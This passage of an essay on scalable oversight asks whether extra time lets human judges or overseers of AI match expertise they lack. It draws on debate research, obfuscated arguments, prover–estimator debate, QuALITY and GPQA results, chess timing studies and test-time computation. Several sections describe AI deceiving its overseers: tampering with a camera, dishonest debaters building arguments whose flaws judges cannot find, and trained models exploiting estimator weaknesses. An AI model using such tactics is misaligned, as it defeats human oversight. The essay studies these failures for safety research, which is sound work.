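The two inspectors should also differ in whether they know what they are missing. The rushed inspector knows that 97 weaknesses remain unchecked and should admit to being unsure, while the outmatched inspector has checked the whole list, found nothing, and may be confident and wrong. Letting judges abstain should therefore prevent many of the rushed inspector's errors but few of the outmatched inspector's. This prediction is weaker for people who can tell that they don't understand the material, such as a surgeon reading a particle physics paper.

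A rushed inspector's errors should be fairly random, while an outmatched inspector's should be systematic. If 50 rushed inspectors each check three weaknesses at random, the chance that at least one of them finds the tampering is 1 − 0.97<sup>50</sup>, or about 78 percent. Fifty outmatched inspectors would all miss the transistor attack, and an AI that discovered this could exploit it every time. This prediction is probably the least reliable of the five, because people in a hurry tend to take the same shortcuts. If all 50 rushed inspectors start with the same three well-known weaknesses, they will do no better than one inspector, and an AI could learn to avoid those three.

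In a debate, the rushed inspector should be able to understand an opponent's rebuttal. When the honest debater names weakness 9, the inspector can check it. The outmatched inspector hears one debater blame a pattern of voltages and the other deny that voltages could have that effect, and may have to choose whoever sounds more convincing. A rebuttal can still help the outmatched inspector if it exposes a contradiction that is visible without knowing any physics.

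Debate researchers took an early interest in judges of this kind. *Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate* describes a move from questions about hidden texts to physics puzzles, partly because the puzzles required concepts unfamiliar and confusing to the judge. In informal debates, the dishonest debater could often avoid precise answers and steer the discussion away from the weak parts of the argument. This fits the prediction about rebuttals, but dishonest debaters might have managed the same with rushed judges.

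### A judge who knows only Newtonian physics

The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has sketched a safety case based on debate. A safety case is a structured argument that a particular AI system is safe to use. The sketch covers a research assistant that is not extremely superhuman, and assumes the human judgments behind the debate reward correct answers reliably enough. One commenter on the sketch doubted that superhuman debaters would learn to convey subtle truths and expected a "manipulation tug-of-war on the judge" instead. A team member replied that a debater who has to defend an argument claim by claim can lose over a single inconsistency, but was unsure whether this would be enough to make honesty win.

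Wei Dai, who has written widely on decision theory and AI safety, raised a different worry in the same discussion, that debate might push judges into unfamiliar questions they could answer only by doing philosophy, which is slow and has produced few formal theories that hold up. Geoffrey Irving, replying for the team, said that a wrong theory can still be useful, and gave Newtonian physics as an example. Wei Dai thought it would be "pretty disastrous" to train an AI by debate using Newtonian physics, in place of human judgment, to answer the physics questions, especially if the AI had adversaries.

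Satellite navigation illustrates the objection. Because of relativity, clocks on navigation satellites gain about 38 microseconds a day on clocks on the ground, long enough for a radio signal to travel 11 kilometers. If two AIs debated whether engineers should set such a clock to run slightly slow before launch, a Newtonian judge would rule against the honest debater, because in Newton's theory time passes at the same rate everywhere. Another thousand hours of Newtonian calculation would only make the judge more certain, and a dishonest debater could win every question of this type.

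In his hopeful answer, Irving distinguished theory A, which the judges know, from a better theory B, which only the AIs know. Judges who can't follow theory B may still know the conditions under which people have tested theory A, such as the range of energies and lengths. An honest debater can then argue that a question falls outside that range and that theory A doesn't settle it. That argument should be easier to explain than theory B. In the satellite debate, the honest debater could say that nobody had compared a clock in orbit with one on the ground to within a few parts in ten billion, and the judge could decline to rule. If this works in general, outmatched judges will sometimes know that they are missing something, contrary to the third prediction.

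Irving pointed out that the limits of Newtonian physics began to appear long before relativity and quantum theory replaced it. That is true, but people found those limits hard to interpret. By 1859, astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit was shifting in a way they couldn't explain with Newton's theory, more than half a century before Einstein accounted for it. Many looked for an undiscovered planet near the sun, which was reasonable because similar reasoning about Uranus had led to the discovery of Neptune in 1846. They knew they were missing something, but not whether it was a fact or a concept. Wei Dai made a similar complaint about philosophical theories, that we can see they fail on some questions but can't formally describe the domain in which they are right.

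Irving also acknowledged that the approach creates a "capability cap", because the AIs know theory B and people can't use it. A cautious developer could accept that in many situations. It would be a serious problem if AIs were competing with one another and theory B gave a decisive advantage to whoever was willing to use it unsupervised.

### Does judging take less understanding than producing?

Defenders of human oversight can reply that people can judge some work they couldn't produce, just as someone can notice a room getting cooler without being able to invent an air conditioner. One response to the post *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* argues that reviewing a paper is easier than writing one, that investigators often catch fraud with a tiny fraction of the effort it took to commit, and that people can tell software is useful to them without being able to write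 it. UK AISI's team made a similar argument for debate, in which a superhuman system presents judges with criticisms they might never have thought of but can still evaluate.

The post itself offers a counterexample from computer science. Writing a program that eventually stops is easy, but no algorithm can determine whether a program will stop for every possible program. A programmer can keep to methods they understand, while a judge has to assess any program submitted. The judge could insist on programs that are easy to check, but would then have to reject some good ones, much as with Irving's capability cap.

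In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), John Wentworth wrote that his broad disagreement with Paul Christiano comes from differing views on whether checking work is generally easier than producing it. He thought there was a significant chance that people would successfully hand most alignment research over to AI, but he did not expect this to work in most cases.

Whether more time would be enough depends largely on what the judge has to check. A tenth-century household that ran an air conditioner for an afternoon would learn that it cools the house, but not that some refrigerants damage the ozone layer if they leak. Chemists worked that out only in the 1970s, about forty years after those refrigerants came into use, so even people who understood how the machine cooled a room had misjudged its safety.

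The result can also mislead overseers. In the vault, people see the diamond only through a camera that the AI can tamper with. And if an action is irreversible, overseers can't wait to see whether it does harm before deciding whether to allow it.

Judging therefore takes less understanding than producing when the judge has a test that the AI cannot fake, that covers every consequence that matters, and that gives a result before any harm is done. Checking whether a machine cools a room nearly meets these conditions, but deciding whether an unfamiliar plan is safe may fall far short of them. The judge then has to rely on criticism from another AI. A criticism about weakness 9 would be enough for any competent inspector, but one about transistors would help only if the critic could first teach the inspector some physics.

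## Could unlimited time close every gap?

The physicist David Deutsch, a founder of quantum computing, argues that no idea is permanently beyond human understanding. If he is right, the inspector who can't make sense of the transistor attack needs only more time, though perhaps a great deal more.

Any general-purpose computer can run every program that any other can, given enough time and memory, so an old laptop could imitate a supercomputer step by step, only far more slowly. In *David Deutsch*, an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Deutsch said that brains are general-purpose computers too, so the only hardware limits on human thought are speed and memory. He argued that people can extend both, since any technology that makes a machine think faster could also speed up our own thinking.

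Another mind might still have concepts we can't form. The astrophysicist Martin Rees has suggested that parts of reality may be beyond our brains, as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. Deutsch replied in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), in a passage that the forum post *david deutsch on universal explainers and ai* quotes at length. He argued that if Rees meant we lack speed and memory, computers can help, as pencil and paper have for centuries. If Rees meant something no machine could remedy, Deutsch thought the claim amounted to saying that part of the world has no explanation, which he compared to believing in Greek gods. Deutsch holds that people can explain anything that can be explained, and he guesses that every real AI will be a "universal explainer" of the same kind.

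In *The Singularity Is Far*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2008) reached a similar view when he asked whether future AIs could be as incomprehensible to us as we are to dogs. Past a certain threshold, every machine can simulate every other, though some are faster. No machine can therefore be as far beyond our computers as they are beyond a finite automaton, a simple machine with a fixed memory. Aaronson inferred that people could still understand the history such AIs made by playing it in "extreme slow motion". An overseer who replayed one hour of an AI's thinking at a ten-thousandth of its speed would need 10,000 hours, or five working years.

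A finite automaton can't check whether the brackets match in an arbitrarily long formula, because it can only count up to a fixed limit, and running it for longer doesn't help. With unlimited scratch paper, it would cross Aaronson's threshold. Commenters on the post about Deutsch disagreed over which side of the threshold people are on. One pointed out that nobody has infinite memory, so the amount we have limits which theories we can entertain. Another answered that we can make more memory whenever we need it. That seems right about storage, but less so about how much a person can hold in mind at once.

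### Cognitive closure

The philosopher Colin McGinn argued in *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989) that humans may be unable to understand some true theories. He called a kind of mind *cognitively closed* to a theory if its ways of forming concepts can never lead to an understanding of it. A theory that is closed to rats may be open to monkeys, and one that is closed to monkeys may be open to us. McGinn thought the link between the brain and consciousness was closed to humans, and that we might be like five-year-olds trying to understand relativity.

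This gives Rees a way out of the choice Deutsch offered. Monkeys presumably can't form the concept of an electron, but electrons aren't supernatural. People could likewise be unable to grasp a theory even if no part of the world were inexplicable. Deutsch answers that people have made a jump to universality that monkeys haven't. He told Patel that even an ape could have a human intellect if someone made intricate changes to its neurons. The ape couldn't make those changes by studying, and it is hard to settle whether people still need a change of that kind. Deutsch knows of no plausible argument for separate levels of universality, so he tentatively assumes there are none. McGinn called the long failure to explain consciousness suggestive but hardly conclusive.

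Vlerick and Boudry (2017), in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, objected that McGinn had shown at most that we can't intuitively grasp a theory of consciousness, and that we might still find and use one. Physicists describe the behavior of particles accurately with Schrödinger's equation, although a particle in two places at once may never make intuitive sense to anyone. An overseer might likewise judge plans well with a theory that never felt intuitive. But physicists trust quantum mechanics because they have tested it thoroughly, and an overseer who gets a theory from the AI under review still has to find out whether it is true.

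### Running a program by hand

Carrying out every step of a computation is less than understanding it. Suppose a clerk with no medical training receives three numbers about a hospital patient, *a* = 2, *b* = 1 and *c* = 3, along with these instructions:

1. Work out *u* = 2*a* − *b* − *c*. If the result is negative, use 0.
2. Work out *v* = *a* + 2*b* − *c*. If the result is negative, use 0.
3. Work out *s* = 4*v* − 3*u* − 1.
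4. If *s* is above 0, write "switch the drug". Otherwise write "keep the drug".

The clerk gets *u* = 0, *v* = 1 and *s* = 3, and writes "switch the drug". If a programmer had accidentally swapped *u* and *v* in the third line, *s* would be −4 and the clerk would write "keep the drug" just as confidently. The clerk can confirm that either program ran correctly but can't tell which one is good for the patient, even after ten years of checking the arithmetic.

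A commenter on the Deutsch post illustrated this objection with the Ackermann function, whose values quickly become enormous. With an infinite notebook and infinite time, the commenter could probably compute one of those values without understanding what it meant. Another commenter cited John Searle's Chinese room, in which a person who knows no Chinese answers Chinese messages by following a rule book. If anything in the room understands Chinese, it is the person and the rule book together, and that doesn't help the person decide whether to send the reply.

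One defender replied that Deutsch never equated running a program with explaining it. That's fair, but it weakens the argument from computers. The theory of computation guarantees that a person with enough paper can run any program, but not that they can explain what it does or why anyone should want the result. And as a critic in the thread observed, people couldn't identify an idea they were unable to think of. They would at most notice that they were confused.

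### Two meanings of "more time"

Deutsch is more persuasive about learning. He told Patel about a man who would like to speak Mandarin but will never want it enough to do the work, and about relatives of his who had to emigrate and very quickly learned languages they had never expected to need.

Suppose an overseer who knows no Chinese has to approve a contract written in Chinese. "More time" could mean *task time*, which the overseer spends on the contract with the knowledge they already have, or *learning time*, which they spend learning what they need to understand it. Without a dictionary or a teacher, a year of task time would help hardly more than an hour. The US Foreign Service Institute, which trains American diplomats, allows about 2,200 class hours for Chinese, after which the overseer could probably read the contract in a day or two.

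This gap is a difference in kind when measured in task time, but a difference of degree when measured in learning time. The same is true of the surgeon who never learned about a drug interaction and the tenth-century householder with the blueprint of an air conditioner. Even McGinn's five-year-olds can study relativity fifteen years later. Only cognitive closure, if it exists, would be a difference in kind on both measures.

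Time to learn doesn't help an overseer who has to decide now. A commenter on the Deutsch post imagined explaining to their kindergarten self what group theory, a branch of algebra, implies for the physics of semiconductors. The child could learn to carry out each logical operation, but would have no idea why, and might not notice if they forgot one.

An overseer needs task time for every verdict but learning time only once. Spread over the 10,000 actions in the earlier example, 2,200 hours of lessons come to about 13 minutes per action. Teaching reviewers a missing concept might therefore take less time than giving them ten hours for each action, provided that somebody knows what to teach and the next model doesn't require a different course.

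Patel doubted that learning can do so much. He cited identical twins who grew up in different families and whose IQ scores still correlate at about 0.8, which suggests that some differences in ability are built in. Deutsch replied that the correlation could come from something researchers have never measured, perhaps in how adults treat young children. He may be right, but he offered this only as a possibility, and a developer can't plan on turning every reviewer into an expert.

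A five-minute limit reduces only the time a judge has for the task. The judge still has decades of learning to draw on, including the language of the story and a sense of how people in stories behave. So even if Deutsch is right that enough time would close every gap, the limit doesn't reproduce the position of an overseer who lacks the necessary concepts.

### When an amount becomes a barrier

Sometimes an overseer lacks only task time but needs more of it than anyone has. Deutsch himself made an exception for problems such as finding the shortest route through a great many cities, and we couldn't solve some of these problems within the age of the universe. In the LessWrong post *why do people think humans are stupid*, DragonGod asked whether an AI could think a thought that no human could ever understand. One commenter replied that calling an AI's advantage "quantitative" doesn't make it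 mostly harmless.

In *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem*, Shlegeris concedes that "too expensive" can amount to "impossible" when actions are so subtle that assessing just one would cost more than the AI project's whole budget.

In the earlier example, reviewers had 2,000 hours in all. The developer can still assess an action that takes 500 hours to review by neglecting other actions. An action that takes 3,000 hours can't be assessed within the budget, and neither can one that nobody could ever understand. The difference between these two still matters for research, because a tool that halved reviewing time would bring the 3,000-hour action within the budget but wouldn't help with the other.

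### Obfuscated arguments

Debate was supposed to make very long reviews practical, because the opposing debater would point the judge to any faulty step. But Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano reported in *Debate update* (2020) that when people debated physics problems, a dishonest debater could often construct an *obfuscated argument*, whose flaw neither debater can locate. Both debaters know that the conclusion is wrong, but the honest one can only say that there must be a mistake somewhere.

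They illustrated this with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number known to be the product of smaller primes that nobody has found. A dishonest debater who claims that it has no smaller factors can divide the possible factors into two ranges and assert that neither range contains one. The honest debater can use a quick test to show that at least one assertion is false, but anyone who could reliably say which one could also factor the number. Barnes and Christiano didn't expect this particular trick to defeat debate, because the honest debater might convince the judge that factoring is unusually hard. They worried more about dishonest arguments that look like ordinary honest ones.

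They also gave a recipe for defending a false claim *F*. The debater chooses a statement *A* that is as likely as not to be true, then asserts both "*A*" and "if *A*, then *F*". Exactly one of these is false. If *A* is true, the "if" statement is false, because *F* is false. If *A* is false, then "*A*" is the false assertion, since logicians count an "if" statement as true whenever its first half is false. But nobody who is unsure about *A* can tell which assertion is false. The debater can then split each assertion in two in a similar way. After ten rounds, the argument has 2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024 steps, and exactly one of them is false.

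Suppose a judge needs ten minutes to check a step and has time for 20 steps. The chance of finding the flaw is 20/1,024, or about 2 percent. An honest argument of the same length would always pass all 20 checks, and the dishonest one would pass them 98 percent of the time. A judge who initially thought the two equally likely and finds no flaw should therefore be 1 / (1 + 0.98) = 50.5 percent confident that the argument is honest.

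Checking every step would take 171 hours. Ten more rounds of splitting would produce over a million steps, which would take 87 years of full-time work to check. In a debate that follows one branch at a time, the dishonest debater only has to write 20 pairs of claims, one per round. The honest debater has to guess the right branch 20 times in a row, and the chance of doing so is about one in a million.

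A missing concept can cause the same trouble, although nobody in this example lacks one. Barnes and Christiano point out that an expert's concepts keep an argument short, and that it becomes very long when the expert restates it in terms a layperson can check. Replacing each step of a five-step argument with ten simpler ones, three times over, produces a lay version with 5,000 steps. The expert may be no better than the layperson at finding an error in that version, because it doesn't follow the way the expert thinks. So even if Deutsch is right that people can explain every idea, some explanations could be too long to trust.

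The evidence for obfuscation is informal. Barnes and Christiano thought debaters could construct obfuscated arguments for every physics question they had studied, but they hadn't systematically asked other experts to look for the flaws. The reading-comprehension experiments with rushed judges were unlikely to reveal the problem, because a 500-character argument about a short story has room for only a few steps, and the judge can look most of them up.

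### Prover–estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changed the rules so that a debater can defeat a false argument without finding its flaw. One AI, the prover, splits its claim into a few subclaims. Another AI, the estimator, states how likely each subclaim is to be true. The prover then chooses one subclaim for the next round and bets on whether its estimate is too high or too low. The prover wins points if the estimator's later estimates are inconsistent with the earlier ones in the predicted direction, and loses points if they are inconsistent in the other direction. A person judges only the last and simplest claim.

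In the example above, the estimator can say that "*A*" and "if *A*, then *F*" each have a 50 percent chance of being true, and that exactly one of them is false. A prover that doesn't know which is false can't tell which estimate is too high, so its bets break even on average. The prover therefore gains almost nothing by lying, even though neither AI ever finds the flaw.

This protection against lying holds on average for any argument, but the estimator needs somewhat more computation than the prover. The computation required grows with 2<sup>3*q*</sup>, where *q* is the number of subclaims per round. That factor is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten, so the prover has to split its claims into small groups. The estimator also needs the same knowledge as the prover. In the comments on *Prover-Estimator Debate*, a summary of the work by Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), Irving acknowledged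 that the guarantee fails if the prover is a stronger or very different model.

An honest prover must meet two further conditions to be sure of winning. It must know the right answer to every subclaim in its argument, and the argument must be *stable*, meaning that small errors about the subclaims can't easily overturn the conclusion. More exactly, if each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being judged wrongly, the probability that the conclusion changes must be at most ρε, for some fairly small number ρ. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of the claim that most studies support a drug. If two-thirds of them do, a quarter of those would have to be wrong to erase the majority, so ρ is 4.

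For a chain of 1,024 steps that must all hold, ρ is 1,024, and a one-in-a-thousand doubt about each step could overturn the conclusion. The protocol can't distinguish a true argument of this kind from a false one, so it rejects both. This is safe, but it discards some correct answers that both AIs can identify.

In a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's summary, Barnes praised the mathematics but said the protocol doesn't solve the examples in the 2020 post. The problem there was to distinguish long honest arguments from obfuscated ones, and a judge could always have stayed safe by ignoring both. Irving agreed that the result shouldn't much change anyone's view of how serious obfuscation is, and said later oversight experiments had lacked the statistical power to detect it. The main theorem in an early preprint also defined stability incorrectly, which the July 2026 version corrects.

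The proof shows that a good enough estimator exists, but building one the way the proof does requires the right answers, so developers would have to hope that ordinary training finds something similar. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tried ordinary training with two copies of a one-billion-parameter language model and questions from QuALITY. Training failed to produce truthful reasoning, and the models settled into strategies that exploited the estimator's weaknesses or conveyed no information. Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between the game's incentives and what models can learn through training, and argue that scale isn't the only problem. But before training, their estimator sometimes failed even to give a valid probability, so these results are weak evidence about how the protocol would work with the best current models.

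## Does more time make up for missing knowledge or skill?

Two sets of multiple-choice questions allow a first comparison between people who lack time and people who lack training. QuALITY supplied the questions for Parrish and colleagues' rushed judges, and GPQA covers graduate-level science. Researchers recorded how well people did on each without an adviser, which gives a few measured points on the curve *a(t)*, an unaided overseer's accuracy after working for time *t*.

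### Forty-five seconds with a story

For *QuALITY*, Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021) had two groups of people check each of their 6,737 questions. The rushed readers first studied the question and its four options, then had 40 seconds to skim or search the text and five more to choose an answer. The unhurried readers read the whole text and answered all 20 questions about it, which took nearly an hour. The researchers labeled a question "hard" if most of its five rushed readers got it wrong, which was true of half the questions.

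At least three of the five rushed readers missed each of these hard questions, so the rushed readers were right at most 40 percent of the time on them. When three new readers answered a sample of the questions with no time limit, their majority vote was right on 89 percent of the hard ones and 97 percent of the others. A majority vote is usually a little more accurate than a single reader, but individual readers with no time limit still agreed with the accepted answer 91 percent of the time across all questions.

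Much of the contrast between 40 and 89 percent comes from how Pang and colleagues chose the hard questions. Suppose all the questions were equally difficult, and every rushed reader had a 48.2 percent chance of answering each one correctly, which was their average across all questions. On about 53 percent of the questions, at least three of the five readers would answer wrong by chance alone. The five readers would average only 31 percent on those questions, but five new rushed readers would average 48 percent on the same questions.

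The real questions differed in difficulty, since unhurried readers and the language models of the time also did worse on the hard half. Still, the fairer comparison uses all the questions. On the full set, accuracy rose from about 48 percent with 45 seconds to 93.5 percent with no limit, a gain of about 45 percentage points from extra reading time alone.

Rushed readers also improved with practice, so a score under a tight time limit partly measures how good someone is at skimming. They averaged 39.5 percent in the first round of data collection and 58.4 percent in the last, although the time limit stayed the same. Pang and colleagues suspect that the readers found better ways to search. The questions changed between rounds, so practice may not explain the whole rise. Still, the rise was much larger than any difference Parrish and colleagues saw when they varied their limit between one and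 two minutes.

QuALITY readers can clearly reach the expert's level in a feasible amount of time. Background knowledge barely helps them. In Michael and colleagues' experiment, judges who were not allowed to see the stories began 91 percent of their debates with between 45 and 55 percent confidence in each of two answers.

### Half an hour outside one's field

*GPQA* (Rein and Bowman, 2023) describes 448 questions that specialists in biology, physics and chemistry wrote to be extremely difficult. People who had or were pursuing a PhD in the relevant field answered 65 percent correctly, or 74 percent leaving out clear mistakes they recognized afterwards. Highly skilled people from outside the field answered only 34 percent correctly, even though they had unrestricted use of the web and spent more than 30 minutes per question on average. Guessing among the four options would give 25 percent.

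A correction for lucky guesses makes the difference starker. If people know the answer to a share *k* of the questions and guess blindly on the rest, their accuracy is

*k* + (1 − *k*)/4.

If people guess blindly whenever they don't know the answer, an accuracy of 34 percent means that the non-experts knew 12 percent of the answers, and 65 percent means that the experts knew 53 percent. In practice, people can often rule out an option or two before guessing, so the non-experts may have properly known even fewer.

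After half an hour, long enough for a QuALITY reader to finish the story, a GPQA non-expert scores only nine percentage points above guessing, while experts score 40 points above it. More time of the same kind would have to be much more productive to close the gap within a working day.

The GPQA figures are a single measurement covering only the first half hour or so. They don't show whether the non-experts were about to level off or would have reached 65 percent after a year, or what they could have done after weeks with a textbook or a tutor. To find out, an experimenter would have to measure the same people again after a day, a week and several months.

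The experts show that years of study can close the gap for some people, though perhaps not for everyone, since people who finish a physics PhD probably had a talent for physics to begin with. The non-experts mostly lacked learning time. They had a search engine, which should have supplied many of the individual facts they were missing, so their poor results suggest that they lacked skill as well as knowledge. A person using a search engine has to know what to search for and how to combine the results correctly.

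### Speed tests and power tests

Psychologists have long argued over whether to time intelligence tests. *Are Speeded Tests Unfair?* gives the usual definitions of speed tests and power tests. In a speed test, the questions are easy, but there are too many for most people to finish, and the score is the number completed. In a power test, everyone has time to attempt every question, and the score is the number correct. Many real tests mix the two by scoring correct answers but stopping most people before the end. A 90-second limit on a QuALITY question turns a power test into this kind of mixture.

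The psychologist L. L. Thurstone defined a person's ability as the difficulty at which they would have an even chance of success given infinite time. If *a(t, E)* is the probability of solving a problem of difficulty *E* in time *t*, a person's ability is the value of *E* for which

*a(∞, E)* = 1/2.

*On the Importance of the Speed-Ability Trade-Off* explains that accuracy on a power test should level off as people slow down, until working even more slowly brings no noticeable improvement. Measuring this maximum therefore doesn't require unlimited time. A power test measures the maximum accuracy a person can reach, while a speed test measures how quickly they reach it. An experiment that uses rushed judges to imitate outmatched ones varies the time judges have to reach their maximum accuracy in order to learn about the maximum itself.

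Gonthier (2023), in *Should Intelligence Tests Be Speeded or Unspeeded?*, compared timed and untimed testing on Raven's matrices, puzzles in which the test-taker works out which of eight figures completes a pattern. The puzzles need almost no background knowledge, so they come close to testing pure reasoning skill. Gonthier had 295 students attempt 18 puzzles of increasing difficulty with no time limit, 20 minutes or 10 minutes.

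Compared with no limit, the 20-minute limit lowered accuracy by 0.35 standard deviations and the 10-minute limit lowered it by 0.59. The average student without a limit did better than about 64 percent of those with 20 minutes and 72 percent of those with 10. These effects are moderate, and much smaller than the difference between skimming a story and reading it.

Nearly all the students without a time limit finished within 20 minutes, taking 12 on average, so the 20-minute limit should have made little difference. But students with the limit worked faster from the first puzzle and finished with half their time unused. They were also less accurate than students without a limit who spent equally long on the same puzzle. So some of the harm came from the pressure of a visible countdown, which an overseer who lacks a concept but has plenty of time would not feel.

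The time limits lowered accuracy by about the same amount on easy and hard puzzles, although students without a limit spent much longer on the hard ones. Even with unlimited time, students solved only about a third of the six hardest puzzles. Gonthier thinks the extra minutes brought diminishing returns. This is decent evidence for a plateau in reasoning, but some students apparently gave up, since the time they spent dropped again on the last few puzzles. A large reward for each correct answer might have kept them working and raised that share.

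The students judged their own performance well. Their confidence fell along with their accuracy, and the two matched about equally well under all three time conditions. The third prediction about the vault inspectors was that rushed people would know they were missing something, and these students did. The experiment can't test the other half of that prediction, that outmatched people would be confidently wrong, because the students who failed the hardest puzzles without a time limit also became less confident as the puzzles got harder.

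### Rushed grandmasters

Researchers can compare time with skill directly in chess. Elo ratings put all players on a single scale, and a player rated 200 points above an opponent should score about 76 percent against them, counting a draw as half a win. A chess program stronger than any person can also grade each move.

Jerad Moxley and colleagues (2012) gave chess players five minutes to find the best move in a position while thinking aloud. *Intuition and deliberation in elite expertise* (Vidulich and Tsang, 2026) summarizes the results. The stronger players had an average rating of 2194, and the weaker ones 1836. Both groups' final moves were significantly better than the first moves they mentioned, especially in difficult positions. The stronger players kept their first idea 22 percent of the time in difficult positions and 73 percent in easy ones, compared with 25 and 50 percent for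 the weaker players.

Thinking for longer therefore helped both the weaker and the stronger players. A separate work, Moxley's *Knowledge Structures and Decision Making in Chess*, found that stronger players had roughly the same advantage at every time limit, even at five seconds per position. If both groups improve equally with more time, a weaker player who thinks for several minutes may match a stronger one who has only a few seconds, but the stronger player will still do better when both have the same time.

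The very best players also play worse with less time. Vidulich and Tsang compared how the same 20 grandmasters played in two tournaments at Wijk aan Zee, a standard one with about three minutes per move and a blitz one with 7.5 seconds. They used a chess program to measure how much each move worsened the player's position, in units of roughly one pawn. The average loss per move rose from 0.20 pawns to 0.38 in blitz, and 18 of the 20 players got worse. The average increase was 1.3 times the standard deviation of the increases, which is a large effect by the usual standards of psychology.

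A grandmaster short of time can still play better than almost anyone with plenty of it. When Garry Kasparov was world champion, he sometimes played several masters or grandmasters at once, so each opponent could think while he was busy at the other boards. Fernand Gobet and Herbert Simon found that he performed at a rating of 2646 in these matches, down from 2750. Critics replied that this was a considerable decline, because it would have put him around 60th in the world. Both observations are true, and both suggest that a lack of time is a smaller handicap for an overseer than a lack of skill. Kasparov still played at about the level of the world's 60th best player with most of his thinking time gone, and his opponents could not reach his usual level by thinking longer during the game.

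### How much time is 200 rating points worth?

Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist and chess master, has estimated how much worse top players play when they have less time. In *A Tiebreak Win and the Problem of Draws* (2018), he used a computer to grade moves and converted the results to the Elo scale. The quality of play fell by 200 to 210 points in events with about a quarter of the standard time, and by 280 to 290 points in the World Rapid championships, which allow ten minutes less than those events.

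Taken literally, a fourfold increase in time is worth 200 points. To make up a deficit of *D* points, a player would then need

4<sup>*D*/200</sup>

times as long. For the 358 points between Moxley's two groups, this comes to 12 times as long. For a deficit of 1,000 points, roughly the distance between a decent club player and a world champion, it comes to 1,024 times as long, or 51 hours for a move on which the champion spends three minutes.

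Even this is probably too generous to the club player. Regan measured how much strong players lose when they have less time, and weak players may not gain as much from having more. The rate also seems to fall as thinking time grows. Players lose about 80 points from the ten-minute difference between the two kinds of fast event. They would lose only about 30 from a 25 to 30 percent cut in the standard time, according to an estimate by the chess master Greg Shahade that Regan thought about right. At a constant 200 points per fourfold change, they would lose 40 to 50. If extra time is already worth less at the standard speed than at the faster ones, hours beyond the standard time are likely to be worth even less.

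Regan called his results preliminary, and not everyone fits them. He rated Magnus Carlsen's play in the fast tiebreak games of the 2018 world championship at 2945, higher than Carlsen's standard rating. But three games are too few to show that Carlsen plays as well when hurried, and Regan acknowledged that a player who wins easily tends to look better than he is.

How long people choose to spend on a decision is weak evidence of how they would do if given more time. *Speed and quality of complex strategic decisions* reports that the longer chess players spent on a move, the less likely they were to find the best one. Vidulich and Tsang similarly found that slow moves in world championship matches were generally worse than fast ones. This is probably because players stop to think when the position is difficult. But in the same matches, errors increased as players approached the deadline at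 move 40 and decreased sharply once they had passed it and received more time. Parrish and colleagues' finding that slower judges were no more accurate than faster ones is therefore also weak evidence about the effect of giving people more time.

Time seems to matter most when a player can calculate. In *When do expert decision makers trust their intuition?* (2022), players at lower skill levels had more trouble with short-term tactics than with long-term strategy, particularly when short of time. A patient player can check the answer to a tactical problem move by move. Deciding which of two quiet positions will be better in 30 moves relies more on experience, and a player gains very little of that in an extra hour.

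### Letting a weaker AI model compute for longer

AI developers also have a commercial interest in whether more time can make up for less ability. A small language model costs less to run than a large one, so it might be cheaper to let the small one work for longer. It can make several separate attempts at a problem and submit one, write out a longer chain of reasoning, or criticize and revise its first answer. Researchers call all of this test-time computation because it happens when the model is in use rather than during training.

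*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) gave an early estimate of how much extra computation during a game makes up for less training. Jones trained programs to play Hex, in which two players try to connect opposite sides of a board. The programs searched through possible continuations before each move. A program trained with ten times as much computation could play equally well with about one-fifteenth as much computation during the game. At that rate, a program with a hundredth of its opponent's training would need about 225 times as much search to match it.

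In Hex, more time can make up for missing knowledge. The rules are complete and a program can determine exactly who has won, so a long enough search will find the best move however little the program has learned. Mathematics is harder to search. Charlie Snell and colleagues (2024) gave a smaller language model extra computation on competition problems and compared it with a model about 14 times larger. The smaller model could do better with the same total computation, but only on problems it already solved some of the time. On the hardest problems, extra computation barely helped, and the larger model did better.

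The exchange rate depends so much on difficulty because of how the chance of success grows with repeated attempts. If a weak model solves a problem with probability *p* on each independent attempt, its probability of solving it at least once in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, the same formula as for random audits.

Suppose a stronger model solves the problem 90 percent of the time on its first attempt. A weak model with a 30 percent chance per attempt needs seven attempts to match that. With a 10 percent chance it needs 22, and with a 1 percent chance it needs 230. If its chance is zero, no number of attempts is enough, as with the inspector facing the transistor attack.

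The calculation also assumes that somebody can tell which attempt succeeded. Without such a check, the model might submit its most common answer. If it gives the right answer 30 percent of the time and one particular wrong answer 40 percent of the time, the most common answer over many attempts will almost certainly be wrong, and adding attempts makes this more likely.

### Four times the budget

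*How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether five current cheap models could catch up with Claude Opus 5.5, a more expensive and much more capable model from Anthropic. Each cheap model used up to four times the computation of a single answer, while Opus answered once. The tasks were competition mathematics, programming, workflows in simulated apps, and command-line jobs. The table gives the number of tasks solved by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the strongest of the cheap models overall.

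| Task | Flash, one answer | Flash, best result with extra computation | Opus 5.5, one answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (60) | 46 | 52 | 57 |
| Programming (100) | 99 | 99 | 93 |
| App workflows (160) | 78 | 82 | 148 |
| Command line (30) | 3 | 3 | 13 |

Flash had no gap to close in programming, where Opus also scored 99 once the researchers supplied a missing software library. In mathematics, extra computation closed about half the gap and cost 3.5 times as much as a single answer. Flash still solved fewer problems than Opus. It cost more than Opus at DeepSeek's peak prices and slightly less at its off-peak prices, which are roughly half as high.

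Extra computation did not especially help the models furthest behind in mathematics. Flash solved six more problems with it, while three of the four weaker models solved three, two and two more, and the fourth solved one fewer. Luck may explain some of these small differences. On command-line tasks, the four weaker models solved nothing on their first attempt. Yang and colleagues then tested two of them with more computation, and both still solved nothing.

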